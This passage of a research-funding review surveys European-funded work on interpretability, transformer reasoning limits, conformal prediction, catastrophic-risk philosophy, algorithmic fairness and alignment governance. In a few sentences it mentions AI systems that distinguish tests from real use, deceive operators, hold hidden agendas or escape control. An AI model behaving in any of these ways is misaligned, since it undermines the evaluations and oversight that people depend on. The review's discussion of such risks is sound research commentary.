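With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the strength is σ(0.7), or about 0.67. If the bank recorded somebody else's debts by mistake and b should be 0, the strength rises to σ(1.6), or about 0.83. The applicant can see how much the debt counted and dispute it. Real units don't come with labels like "debt", though, so somebody has to work out what each one stands for.

The graph performs the same calculation as the smaller network, so any loss of faithfulness comes from the merging. Comparing outputs may not reveal this loss. Suppose two units output 0.2 and 0.8, and the next layer adds them to get 1. Replacing both with one unit that outputs 0.5 and is counted twice also gives 1, but neither original unit had an output of 0.5, so the graph misrepresents what happened inside the original network. Researchers therefore also test *structural* faithfulness by comparing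 the merged units with the originals.

SpArX was designed for simple layered networks. A person can read a graph with a few dozen arguments, but a graph of a large language model would need far more.

### Looking inside models

Belinkov's Control-LM has focused on large language models from the start. According to CORDIS, its first objective is to learn how models store and recall information and to develop ways to update it. Belinkov also plans to study how models reason and how training produces their internal mechanisms, and to build a standard benchmark for such research. The plan includes repairing "problems stemming from alignment steps", so Belinkov sees alignment training as a possible source of faults as well as a remedy.

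A common technique in this field is *activation patching*, which can show where a model processes a fact. It works like this:

1. Researchers give the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and it assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.9.
2. They scramble the words "Eiffel Tower", and the probability falls to 0.1.
3. They run the scrambled version again, but copy in one layer's activations from the first run. If the probability rises to 0.7, that layer has restored (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 75%, of what was lost.

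Patching gives better evidence than LORE of what caused an answer, because it changes the model's computation and measures the effect, while LORE only observes the system's answers. But this evidence doesn't guarantee that researchers can control the model. For example, a model edited to give Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location may not give Italy as its country. Faults such as dishonesty are even harder to patch, because there is often no scrambled version of the question that isolates the dishonest part.

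Maron's project, GDLNeuralArt, is about training neural networks on the weights, internal representations and gradients of other networks. In principle, such a network could detect tampering in models on a public website without running them.

Learning from weights is difficult because very different sets of weights can describe the same model. If two units in a layer swap places, along with their connections, the model's outputs stay the same but the list of weights changes. Ten units can be arranged in 10! ways, or about 3.6 million. A network that reads weights as an ordinary list would have to learn that all these arrangements are equivalent. Maron's title uses the term "symmetry-aware" learning, which means building the equivalence into the network's design. Even then, the network needs many trained models as examples, and these take little compute to produce only if they are small.

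### Parity and reliable reasoning

Hahn's REALM project is about why language models make mistakes when facts depend on one another. Saarland University's *ERC Starting Grant* (2026) gives the example of a staff rota that depends on when materials will arrive and which production steps need them. Hahn plans to develop a theory of how training conditions affect a model's ability to reason, and hopes to use it to predict and prevent errors. The theory will focus on *inductive bias*, the assumptions a learning algorithm uses to generalize from examples to new cases. The grant is worth €1.5 million over five years.

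*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) had already explained one such bias. The paper won a best paper award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language technology, according to the conference archive. Its main example is *parity*, whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The string 1011 has three ones, so its parity is odd. Flipping any one bit makes the parity even.

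The *average sensitivity* of a function is the number of single-bit flips that change its answer, averaged over all strings:

| Function | Average sensitivity for 3 bits | For n bits |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority (the more common bit) | 1.5 | Grows like √n |
| Parity | 3 | n |

Suppose a network has been trained on every three-bit string except 111. The strings most similar to 111 are 110, 101 and 011. If the task is majority, the answer for all three is 1, so a network that gives similar strings similar answers will get 111 right. The same network will get 111 wrong if the task is parity, because those three strings are even and 111 is odd. Changing one bit always changes the parity, so the same problem arises for any string left out of training.

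Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, have a strong tendency to give similar answers to similar inputs. They combine information from different positions by taking weighted averages. If a transformer averages n bits equally, flipping one changes the average by 1/n, or only 0.001 for a string of 1,000. To compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even, the network has to turn this tiny difference into the opposite answer. It can do this with very large weights, or with layer normalisation, which divides numbers by their spread and so magnifies them when the spread is small. But magnifying the difference also magnifies any small error in the weights.

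Hahn and Rofin turned this into a theorem. Write T(x) for the output of a transformer that computes parity correctly, with +1 for even and −1 for odd, and T′(x) for its output after a very small random change to the weights. For very long strings, the average of

(T′(x) − T(x))²

is at least 1 − δ, where δ becomes tiny in wide networks. An average of 1 is what a network would get by giving the answer 0 every time, so even a tiny change can destroy everything the network knew about parity. Training adjusts weights in small steps and is unlikely to find such an isolated solution, or to hit it exactly enough for the network to work on longer strings.

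*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts Hahn's 2020 proof that a simplified transformer, in which each attention head attends to only one position, cannot compute parity. Other researchers have since constructed a more realistic transformer that can. Training also sometimes succeeds on short strings. In Hahn and Rofin's 39 successful runs with 25 bits, the network became much more fragile at the moment it learned the task.

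The theorem applies only to very long inputs and to transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas most chatbots process text from left to right. It describes where the solutions are but not how training moves towards them.

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained five small transformers that read from left to right on 65,536 examples of eight-bit parity. The models got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their own training examples right, barely better than guessing. A lack of examples can't explain the failure, because there are only 256 eight-bit strings. The researchers suspect that sensitivity, one of the seven theories they compared, comes closest to the real cause.

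By their count, sensitivity correctly predicted the result for six of the nine tasks it applied to. It didn't mark the other three as hard, but the transformers still failed to learn them reliably. High sensitivity is therefore a useful warning, but models can also fail to learn tasks with low sensitivity.

A model can avoid the problem by writing down intermediate steps. For 1011, it would record the parity after each bit: odd, odd, even, odd. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays low however long the string is. Altabaa and colleagues tested five large language models without step-by-step reasoning, and none could reliably compute parity at 128 bits. With reasoning switched on, the 2025 model GPT-5 solved parity and most of the other tasks at that length.

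It still matters for models that answer immediately. Suppose a factory log records every press of a button that toggles a valve between open and shut. A model that misses one press will get the valve's current state wrong, so an operator should have the model track the state press by press. Even then, each step must be very reliable, because a model with a 99.9% chance of getting each step right has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 presses without a mistake.

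Cotterell's CoGenT is also about what transformers compute and how well they generalise. Another task that Altabaa and colleagues tested connects these questions. The model must find an earlier appearance of the current symbol and copy the symbol that followed it. Interpretability researchers have found a circuit for this, called an induction head, in language models of many sizes. Small transformers learned to do one such lookup, and some could do it on inputs eight times longer than any in training. They could do two lookups in a row only on the shortest inputs, and they never succeeded at three. Most of the theories predicted that all these versions would be easy, because a transformer with the right weights can do them.

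### What learning theory can guarantee

Learning theorists also ask how far anyone can trust a model after training. One answer comes from a method called conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days patients will stay. The staff take 99 past patients who weren't in the training data and rank the model's errors from smallest to largest. If q is the 90th smallest error, then for a new patient

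P(|Y − f(X)| ≤ q) ≥ 0.9,

where X is what the hospital knows about the patient, f(X) is the prediction and Y is the actual stay. If q is three days, the staff can add three days either side of each prediction and expect the range to be right at least 90% of the time. This probability covers the choice of the 99 past patients as well as the new one.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, which will have wider ranges.

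The guarantee assumes that the 100 patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. It also holds only on average. Suppose 90% of patients have common illnesses and the range is right for 95% of them, while the other 10% have rare illnesses and the range is right for only 45% of them. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9, which meets the guarantee.

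Now suppose a specialist clinic nearby closes and half of the hospital's new patients have rare illnesses. The rate falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45, or 70%. The guarantee has failed because the mix of patients has changed, even though the model and the illnesses are the same.

The damage is limited if the new conditions are close enough to the old. If D is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions, the range is still right at least 0.9 − D of the time. In the hospital, D is at most 0.4, so the formula guarantees at least 50%, and the true figure is 70%. If the new cases are entirely unlike the old ones, D is 1 and the formula gives no guarantee.

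Altabaa and colleagues found a failure of this kind when they trained transformers to handle nested brackets. The networks did well at the lengths they had trained on, but those trained on inputs of up to 32 symbols failed on longer ones, which a test at the training lengths would not have revealed. An AI system that could tell a test from real use would cause a similar problem, because its behaviour in the test would no longer be a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere.

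Judging by their titles, the four newest learning-theory grants are about different parts of this problem. Neu's AUQuant is on measuring uncertainty in learning and decision making. Decisions alone can break exchangeability. If the hospital starts sending patients home early because the model predicts a short stay, the model's predictions change the outcomes it will later learn from.

Fortuin's AutoBayes will rely on Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many possible sets of weights w according to how plausible each set is, given the data D:

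p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

If three plausible networks give a tumour a 90%, 60% and 20% chance of being malignant, the doctor can tell from their disagreement that the data don't settle the question. But the networks can agree and all be wrong, especially about cases unlike any in the data. The result also depends on which weights the researchers thought plausible beforehand.

Bach's TOURMALET is subtitled *Graphical models strike back*. Graphical models represent which quantities depend on which, and were much more prominent before deep learning became dominant. The title also includes "calibration". A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions to which it gives an 80% chance come true. Calibration is useful but not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people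 decide when to take an umbrella.

Tzamos's COMFORMAL studies the computational side of reliable learning. A method may be reliable in theory but take far too long to run. For example, if somebody has corrupted ten of a hundred data points, a computer could look for them by trying every way of leaving out ten points, but there are about 17 trillion ways. Researchers want an algorithm that gives nearly the same protection in a reasonable time, or a proof that none exists.

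### Is it safety research under another name?

Defenders of free choice could argue that much of this research is AI safety under a different label. Belinkov's funding is the best evidence for this. In January 2023, Belinkov and David Bau of Northeastern University won money from Open Philanthropy for an "Initiative for the Interpretable Control of Artificial Intelligence", according to Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2023). Technion (2024) announced Belinkov's ERC grant the following year. Open Philanthropy names safety as its goal and the ERC sets no topic, but both funded his work on understanding and controlling AI models.

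This supports the claim about labels, but it is less encouraging about whether ERC funding led to research that would not otherwise have happened. Open Philanthropy was funding research on interpretable control before the ERC was, so the ERC didn't bring Belinkov to the topic.

A stricter test is whether other people use the results. Hahn and Rofin's theorem passes this test only if "safety" includes reliability. Altabaa and colleagues, at Yale and Microsoft Research, cite it as one of their seven theories and test its predictions. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites it in discussing why language models struggle to find a path through a simple graph, where the whole answer depends on one target. Both papers are about what models can be relied on to do, not about alignment.

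The theorem also came out two years before Hahn won the ERC grant, and its acknowledgements list no funder. Similarly, the first LORE paper appeared in 2018, and Giannotti's grant came in 2019. These cases suggest that the ERC is good at finding people who already have a promising idea, but they don't show what its funding added.

SpArX is the clearest example of a result without visible use in safety research on advanced AI. The follow-up work comes from explainable AI. *ILLC* (2025) improves the method's structural faithfulness, and *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, by Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, studies how shrinking the network affects the explanations. Toni co-wrote the second paper, so part of the follow-up comes from the same group. Safety researchers may have used SpArX in work beyond these two papers, but the small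 size of the networks it handles would be a good reason not to.

Computational argumentation, Toni's field, may still be useful to AISI's work on debate. A debate's judge needs to know which arguments survive the attacks on them, and the field has studied this question for years. A directed call could bring the question to argumentation researchers who haven't noticed the connection to debate.

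## ERC grants on fairness, AI governance and catastrophic risk

In 2015 the ERC gave about €2 million to Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and author of *Superintelligence*, to study decisions about speculative but potentially catastrophic threats. The project, UnPrEDICT, is the clearest example of ERC funding for work on catastrophic risk from AI. Other ERC projects study discrimination by AI systems already in use, or who controls such systems, and people disagree about whether that counts as safety research.

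### UnPrEDICT

The precautionary principle is, roughly, that when an activity could cause serious harm, people should take precautions without waiting for scientific certainty. Bostrom wanted to supplement or replace it. The project summary on CORDIS gives two reasons. Following the principle requires more research into the uncertainties, but that research can itself be dangerous, for example when virologists make a virus more infectious to study it. The principle also leaves out moral uncertainty, although many decisions depend more on ethical questions than scientific ones.

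Estimates of a distant catastrophe's harm can depend heavily on the discount rate, an ethical choice that no experiment can settle. If a technology would kill a billion people 200 years from now, someone who gives future lives the same weight as present ones counts a billion deaths. Someone who discounts them by 2% a year divides by 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52, and counts 19 million. At 5% a year, the figure is about 58,000.

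UnPrEDICT had three work packages. The one on moral uncertainty combined it with voting theory, which in its simplest form means treating each moral view as a voter with as many votes as the view is probable. For example, someone deciding about a risky experiment might be torn between three views:

| Moral view | Probability of being right | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
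| Future generations matter most | 40% | Ban | Regulate | Allow |
| Present benefits matter most | 35% | Allow | Regulate | Ban |
| Shared control matters most | 25% | Regulate | Allow | Ban |

Regulation wins the vote because it beats a ban by 60% to 40% and permission by 65% to 35%, even though the most probable view favours a ban. One weakness of this method is that rankings leave out how much is at stake, so a view on which the experiment risks human extinction gets no more votes than one on which it is slightly distasteful.

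The second work package was about factual uncertainty. One of its papers, by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), put an upper bound on the natural rate of human extinction. Humans have survived for 200,000 years, and the chance of that would have been less than one in a million if the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 each year. The true rate is therefore very probably lower. However, nobody could have observed the opposite result, which complicates the inference. Similarly, if an all-out nuclear war would leave no historians, every historian will find a past without one, however likely it was. Anders Sandberg and colleagues studied whether this effect, called the *anthropic shadow*, makes people underestimate the risk of nuclear war.

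The third work package applied the theory to three cases, originally geoengineering, biotechnology that could be misused, and "automation and machine intelligence". By the last report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, information hazards had replaced geoengineering. Information hazards are facts that could help somebody do harm, such as how to make a dangerous virus.

The European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2014 results List of principal investigators* (2015) shows that panel SH3 chose the project. The panel's other two grants that year were for research on pedestrian and bicycle traffic and on complex families. The ERC then had six panels for the social sciences and humanities, rather than today's eight, so SH3 did not cover the same fields as it does now. The list and CORDIS both give the project's title as "Uncertainty and Precaution: Environmental Decisions Involving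 Catastrophic Threats". The title has "Ethical" instead of "Environmental" in the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) and in the announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford.

Only 34 of 525 proposals in the social sciences and humanities won a grant in that round, according to Research Professional News' *8 per cent success rate for ERC advanced grants* (2015). An ERC panel therefore funded research on human extinction in a very competitive year. This is some evidence that reviewers don't find such work too speculative, but Bostrom was already famous, and a less established researcher might have failed with the same proposal.

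The grant's effect is harder to judge. It was worth €2,066,976 over five years from October 2015, though the last reporting period ran to March 2021, according to the *Uncertainty and Precaution* page on Opendata, web and dolomites, a site that republishes CORDIS data. The institute said the money would let Bostrom and the team "continue their work on existential risk", so the ERC was not starting a new line of research. During the project, Open Philanthropy recommended awards to the same institute of up to £13.3 million over three years, according to its partner foundation, Good Ventures. That is up to about £4.4 million a year, compared with roughly €410,000 from the ERC. The ERC grant came first, but the institute might well have found the money elsewhere.

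CORDIS lists 14 outputs for the *Uncertainty and Precaution* project, four of which have AI in the title. One of these, *The Windfall Clause* (2020), is about AI companies promising in advance to share any extraordinary profits. The list includes no general replacement for the precautionary principle. The last progress report still describes a "new theoretical and policy framework" as future work, but parts of the report seem out of date, since it covers a period that ended in 2021 and announces a workshop for mid-2020. The project's best-known results came from its case studies, and they answer somewhat different questions from the one in the proposal.

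### A vulnerable world and AI services

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Before physicists worked it out, nobody knew that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories. If people could have made them at home from common materials, cities might not have survived.

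Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually reach capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing something dangerous, no institution can solve global problems over the objections of states, and people's motives vary widely. Suppose one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and could do it alone. That would be about 8,000 people, and police forces that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore considers very extensive surveillance and much stronger global governance as possible protections, but he doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that these measures would be worth their risks.

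The main reply is that the protection could be as bad as the threat. A government that can watch everyone all the time can also prevent anyone from ever removing it, and a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges this danger. People disagree about which risk is greater, and nobody has good estimates of either.

Another reply is that inventions also help defenders. A different paper from the same grant, by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, is useful here. They argued that as both sides invest more in a conflict, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. For a simple version, take a program with 100 security flaws, and suppose that attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p. The chance that the attackers find at least one flaw the defenders missed is

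1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰⁰.

This is about 10% when p is 0.1%, nearly 100% when p is 50%, and about 10% when p is 99.9%. More powerful tools could therefore make software less safe for a while and then safer. The pattern is less reassuring in the case of a home-made nuclear bomb, because a city has no list of flaws that someone could fix beforehand.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, wrote the project's main report on AI, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Much of the writing on AI risk, including Bostrom's, described a superintelligence as a single agent pursuing its own long-term goals. Drexler argued that general capability doesn't require such an agent. Developers build AI systems to perform tasks, so they could cover almost every task with a growing collection of services, including services that build other services. AI could then greatly speed up AI research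 without any system trying to improve itself. People could limit each service's task, time and resources, and use separate systems to check its work.

Critics replied that agents are more useful. A company launching a product could ask one service for a design, another for a price and a third for advertisements, but somebody would have to coordinate them. A single agent that handled everything could be faster and cheaper, so competition would favour it even if the services were safer. A large enough collection of services might also start to behave like an agent nobody had designed.

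Developments since 2019 partly support both sides. Language models can perform a wide variety of tasks after one general course of training, which fits poorly with the idea of separately developed services, and companies now sell them as agents. But developers also divide work among many copies with narrow instructions and have some models check others, much as Drexler proposed. It is still unclear whether this makes the whole system safe.

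### Fair social computing

Krishna Gummadi of the Max Planck Society won an Advanced Grant of €2,487,500 in the 2017 call, according to CORDIS. His project, FairSocialComputing, was about systems people use to deal with each other, such as search engines, online markets and programs that assess borrowers. The proposal on CORDIS sets out ten principles of fairness in three groups. For a loan, *distributive* fairness is about who gets the money, *procedural* fairness about how the program decides, and *informational* fairness about whether applicants can find out what it did.

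Gummadi's main tool was the fairness constraint. A program that learns from data normally minimises its errors. With a constraint, it must find the smallest error it can while also satisfying a condition such as

|(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)| ≤ c.

Here N is the number of people, zᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on person i's group, z̄ is the average of these values, and d(xᵢ) is how far that person lies above or below the line between approval and refusal. The sum measures whether one group tends to lie further above the line than the other.

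Suppose two loan applicants from one group score 2 and 1, and two from another score 0 and −1. The left side is then 0.5, and the groups' average scores differ by 2. If the bank sets c at 0.1, training must reduce that difference to 0.4 or less. A smaller c brings the averages closer together but usually makes the program less accurate. Equal averages also don't guarantee equal approval rates, because a few very high scores can raise the average of a group with many refusals.

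According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, the FairSocialComputing team audited social media advertising and found that platforms leaked users' private data to advertisers and gave users incomplete explanations of why they saw an advertisement. Advertisers could also target job, housing and loan offers in discriminatory ways. These studies led some widely used platforms to change how they operate.

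The team also studied online marketplaces, where fairness to buyers can conflict with fairness to sellers. If two sellers have nearly identical products, always showing the slightly better one first is good for buyers but may leave the other seller with hardly any sales. Alternating which product appears first would make very little difference to buyers. Some of this work examined how a marketplace that sells its own products can favour them in its recommendations.

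The publications CORDIS lists for *Foundations for Fair Social Computing* show how far an ERC team can move from its original topic. They include papers on whether neural networks and people treat the same images as similar, which is close to robustness research, and papers on Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions. Researchers who choose their own work can move towards other parts of safety, but they can just as easily move away from it.

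### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

The FairSocialComputing report mentions COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The program's maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which can be true even if ProPublica's claim is also true.

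To see why, imagine a program that assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups. In group A, 50% would reoffend, and in group B, 20% would. In both groups, the program flags 80% of those who would reoffend and wrongly flags 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
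| Of these, wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
| All flags | 500 | 320 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

The program makes errors at the same rates in both groups, so it is fair by one standard. But half of the flags in group B are wrong, so a judge should be much less confident in a flag if the defendant comes from that group. The program is therefore unfair to group B by another standard, which requires flags to be equally reliable in both groups.

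The engineers could try to make flags equally reliable. Let p be the share of a group that would reoffend, t the share of those people the program catches, and v the share of flags that are right. The share of harmless people it wrongly flags must then be

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. To raise v to 80% in group B while still catching 80% of those who would reoffend, the program could wrongly flag only 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% of the others. A flag would then be equally reliable in both groups, but a person who would not reoffend would be four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

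If the two groups reoffend at different rates, a program that catches the same share of reoffenders in each can meet both standards only if it makes no false flags or catches no reoffenders. Better engineering can reduce the conflict but can't settle which standard should take priority. A defendant who would never reoffend probably cares most about the risk of a false flag, while a judge cares about how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend.

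Even the rates in the table may be misleading. Courts know who was arrested again, not who committed another crime, so if the police watch group A more closely, its measured rate will be too high. Banks have a related problem, since they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

### Valera's society-aware machine learning

Isabel Valera of Saarland University co-wrote the main paper on fairness constraints with Gummadi and others, then won a Starting Grant in the 2021 call. Valera's project, SAML, starts from the complaint that the owners of a technology have had too much say in what counts as ethical. According to CORDIS's *A society-aware approach for fair algorithms*, it also includes the consumers affected by an algorithm and the regulators who set the rules. Each of the three groups has a measurable goal, such as profit for a company, access to information for its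 users, or less polarisation for a regulator.

These goals are measured in different units, so the project has developed ways to compare them. Suppose one lending model earns €5 million with a 12-point gap between two groups' approval rates, a second earns €4.8 million with a 3-point gap, and a third earns €4.7 million with a 4-point gap. Everyone can reject the third because the second earns more and has a smaller gap. The parties must still negotiate over the first two, but they can see that narrowing the gap from 12 points to 3 would cost €200,000.

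SAML also covers the effects of decisions over time. In a simplified example, 90% of people with good credit keep it each year. If a bank's lending helps 30% of people with poor credit in one group recover each year, but only 10% in another, the shares with good credit will settle at 75% and 50%, wherever they started. Raising the second group's rate to 30% would eventually bring both shares to 75%. Valera and colleagues look for policies that reach a chosen fair state like this while earning the owner as much as possible.

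The team also found that checking approvals alone can miss discrimination. A bank may approve the same share of men and women but charge women higher interest. The team calls such loan terms "non-binary treatment" and has developed methods to measure and correct unfairness in them. Statistical measures of fairness can also differ from legal ones, so a company could satisfy a statistical measure and still lose in court. Kanubala and Valera (2025) also examined where the two differ for people who belong to several groups at once, such as older women from an ethnic minority.

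Some of this work now concerns language models. A study in Saarland University's *Society-Aware Machine Learning (SAML)* project examines how the fairness of language models that approve or refuse loans depends on how a table of applicants' details is turned into text. This is a fairly direct answer to the objection that ERC research on small systems won't carry over to newer ones.

The project has not yet shown that it can bring about the promised agreement between the parties. CORDIS's *Society-Aware Machine Learning*, the progress report up to July 2025, describes causal models, ways to weigh goals and methods for long-term fairness, but no case in which a company, its customers and a regulator used them to settle a dispute. The project also gave less attention in this period to polarisation on social media, one of its two planned applications, than to fairness.

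Another ERC-funded fairness project, Fariba Karimi's NetFair, examines how AI in online social networks adds to inequality, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *Fariba Karimi Awarded ERC Starting Grant*. A recommendation system that always suggests well-connected people can make them even better connected.

### Alignment as a political practice

Robert Gorwa's ALIGNING-AI is one of the Starting Grants of September 2026. The project is about governing generative AI from inside and outside, and its subtitle on the ERC list is "The Politics and Practices of AI 'Alignment'". Gorwa works at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center and wrote a book on how governments shape the rules of online platforms, according to CSDI's *Robert Gorwa*. The project is too new to have results, but existing research gives an idea of what treating alignment as politics involves.

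Developers often align a language model by asking people to compare pairs of answers. They then train a second model to score answers so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If 70% of the raters prefer A, its score will be about 0.85 higher. A language model trained to get the highest score will then learn to give answer A, even though 30% of the raters wanted B. The company's choice of raters, and the instructions it gives them, can therefore decide what everyone else gets to read.

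Ilija Bogunovic's AlgoAlign, the pluralistic alignment project on the ERC list of November 2026, treats the 30% as a technical problem, judging by the phrase "efficient algorithms" in its title. A political scientist would also ask who picked the raters, who profits from the result and how users can object. Better algorithms could give different users different answers about poetry or religion, but some choices apply to everyone, because a chatbot that helps one person forge a document may harm someone else.

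*Autocompleting inequality*, an article based on AI developers' own documentation, describes this kind of training as "social ordering" that reproduces some social hierarchies and weakens others. It argues that commercial needs are the most important values behind alignment. Tech Policy Press' *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* similarly treats alignment as how companies control their models' output. This view usefully corrects the idea that alignment simply means making AI good. But a company's documents show the reasons it gives in public, so they are limited evidence of why its engineers made particular choices. Research conducted inside companies could provide better evidence, if they granted access.

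Older ERC grants cover related governance questions. Mireille Hildebrandt won an Advanced Grant through the law and politics panel for CoHuBiCoL, a project on "computational law" (European Research Council, *ERC Advanced Grants 2017 List of Principal Investigators*, 2018). Lina Dencik's STATETECH has €2.5 million to study public bodies' use of AI and the firms that supply it, for example in systems that look for benefit fraud (Goldsmiths, *€2.5 million project examines use of AI and platform providers*).

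### Do fairness and governance belong under safety?

People who want a broad definition of safety start from harm. In their view, someone who wrongly loses a benefit because of a computer program has been harmed by an AI system that didn't do what society wanted. In *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a Tech Policy Press discussion with Gorwa and others, one speaker noted that some researchers worry about a model escaping, but saw "a huge array of other kinds of risks" once companies build AI into ordinary communications. The speaker doubted that proposals such as an international agency would ever be detailed enough to deal with them. The doctoral network alignAI also takes a broad view, with fairness as one of the two principles behind its work on aligning language models.

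There is also a technical argument that aligning an AI system means turning a vague human value into something a machine can optimise, which fairness researchers have been doing for years. They have learned that two reasonable definitions of fairness can contradict each other, as in the reoffending example. More capable AI doesn't remove this problem. If the program caught 95% of those in each group who would reoffend and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others, its flags would be right 95% of the time in group A but only 83% in group B. Audits like Gummadi's also give outsiders good practice in checking powerful systems that companies won't open up.

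The case for a narrow definition of safety is that fairness and control are different problems with different solutions. Progress on fairness might not reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system, because a system that treats every group equally could still deceive its operators. A perfectly obedient system could also carry out an unjust policy. A funder that counts work on both fairness and control as safety can report a large safety budget while paying for almost no research on control.

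The Alignment Project gives an idea of what a narrow programme pays for. The AI Security Institute describes one project, Scientist AI, as a design in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with training intended to reduce deception and hidden agendas. Another project, by the Yale economist Dirk Bergemann, applies the theory of incentives and information to alignment and control. So a narrow definition can include work in the social sciences if it would help people keep control of an AI system.

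Any total depends heavily on the definition used. UnPrEDICT, FairSocialComputing and STATETECH together received about €7.1 million. If only research on advanced AI counts, the total falls to about €0.7 million, assuming UnPrEDICT spent a third of its money on its AI case study.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly answering different questions. It would be odd to leave out fairness when asking whether the ERC funds research that makes AI systems better for the people they affect, but misleading to include it when asking whether the ERC is doing enough about loss of control. The fairness grants fit grade 2 because they fund research on a property of learning systems. UnPrEDICT and the governance grants fit the grades less well because most of their work is about human decisions and institutions. ALIGNING-AI investigates alignment rather than trying to achieve it, so counting it in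 grade 1 alongside AlgoAlign would exaggerate how much the ERC spends on aligning AI.

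## What Marie Skłodowska-Curie grants fund and whom they train

Marie Skłodowska-Curie grants mainly fund people, so their value for AI safety depends on what those people learn and whether they go on to do safety research. The doctoral network on alignment, alignAI, runs until August 2028, so it is too early to know what its candidates will do afterwards. There is better evidence on how researchers win these grants and what they work on.

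### How evaluators score proposals

ERC panels consider only excellence, while MSCA evaluators score excellence, impact and implementation separately. The criteria below are from a November 2025 draft of the current rules, the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025). Their weights match those in the European Commission's *Evaluation Form (HE MSCA)* (2021).

| Criterion | Weight | Doctoral networks | Postdoctoral fellowships |
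|---|---|---|---|
| Excellence | 50% | Research aims, methods, training programme, supervision | Research aims, methods, supervision and training, the fellow's experience |
| Impact | 30% | Benefits for doctoral training and innovation in Europe, candidates' careers, plans for spreading results, expected effects on science, society and the economy | The fellow's career, plans for spreading results, expected effects on science, society and the economy |
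| Implementation | 20% | Work plan, risks, partners | Work plan, risks, host |

Each score runs from 0 to 5. If a proposal gets E for excellence, I for impact and Q for implementation, its total out of 100 is

10E + 6I + 4Q.

Raising the impact score by 0.5 points therefore adds as much to the overall score as raising the excellence score by 0.3 points. A proposal needs at least 3 on each criterion and 70 overall to be eligible for funding, but it usually needs far more than that to win.

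Under these weights, MSCA evaluators can rank a very good proposal on detecting deception by AI systems above an excellent one on video compression, while an ERC panel should prefer the video proposal. Suppose the video project scores 4.8 for excellence, 4.4 for impact and 4.7 for implementation, and the deception project scores 4.6, 4.9 and 4.7. The weighted totals are then 94.2 out of 100 for the deception project and 93.2 for the video project.

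An applicant can therefore argue from social need, which could decide a close contest but couldn't make up for a weak proposal. The expected effects on science, society and the economy are one of three aspects of a fellowship's impact, and one of four for a network. Evaluators don't score the aspects separately, but if they weighted them equally, these effects would be worth about 10 points out of 100 for a fellowship and 7.5 for a network.

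The emphasis on training could also put alignment proposals at a disadvantage. Evaluators consider the supervisors' experience, and a field as young as alignment may have few professors who have already supervised several doctoral candidates to completion.

Applicants who use or develop AI must also show that it is technically robust. According to the application template, quoted in the *Policy Brief* (2025) from MSCA-NET, the programme's network of national advisers, an AI system should be able to deal with possible failures, minimise unexpected harm and explain decisions that significantly affect people's lives. The requirement applies as much to a project that uses AI to find antibiotics as to one on alignment, so it encourages careful engineering without directing any money to safety research.

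### Applications and success rates

Competition for both main schemes has become much harder:

| Call | Proposals | Grants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral Networks 2024 | about 1,400 | 149 | 10.6% |
| Doctoral Networks 2025 | 1,616 | 141, later 150 | 8.7%, later 9.3% |
| Doctoral Networks 2026 | 1,939 | more than 150 expected | about 8% |
| Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 | 17,066 | 1,610 | 9.6% |
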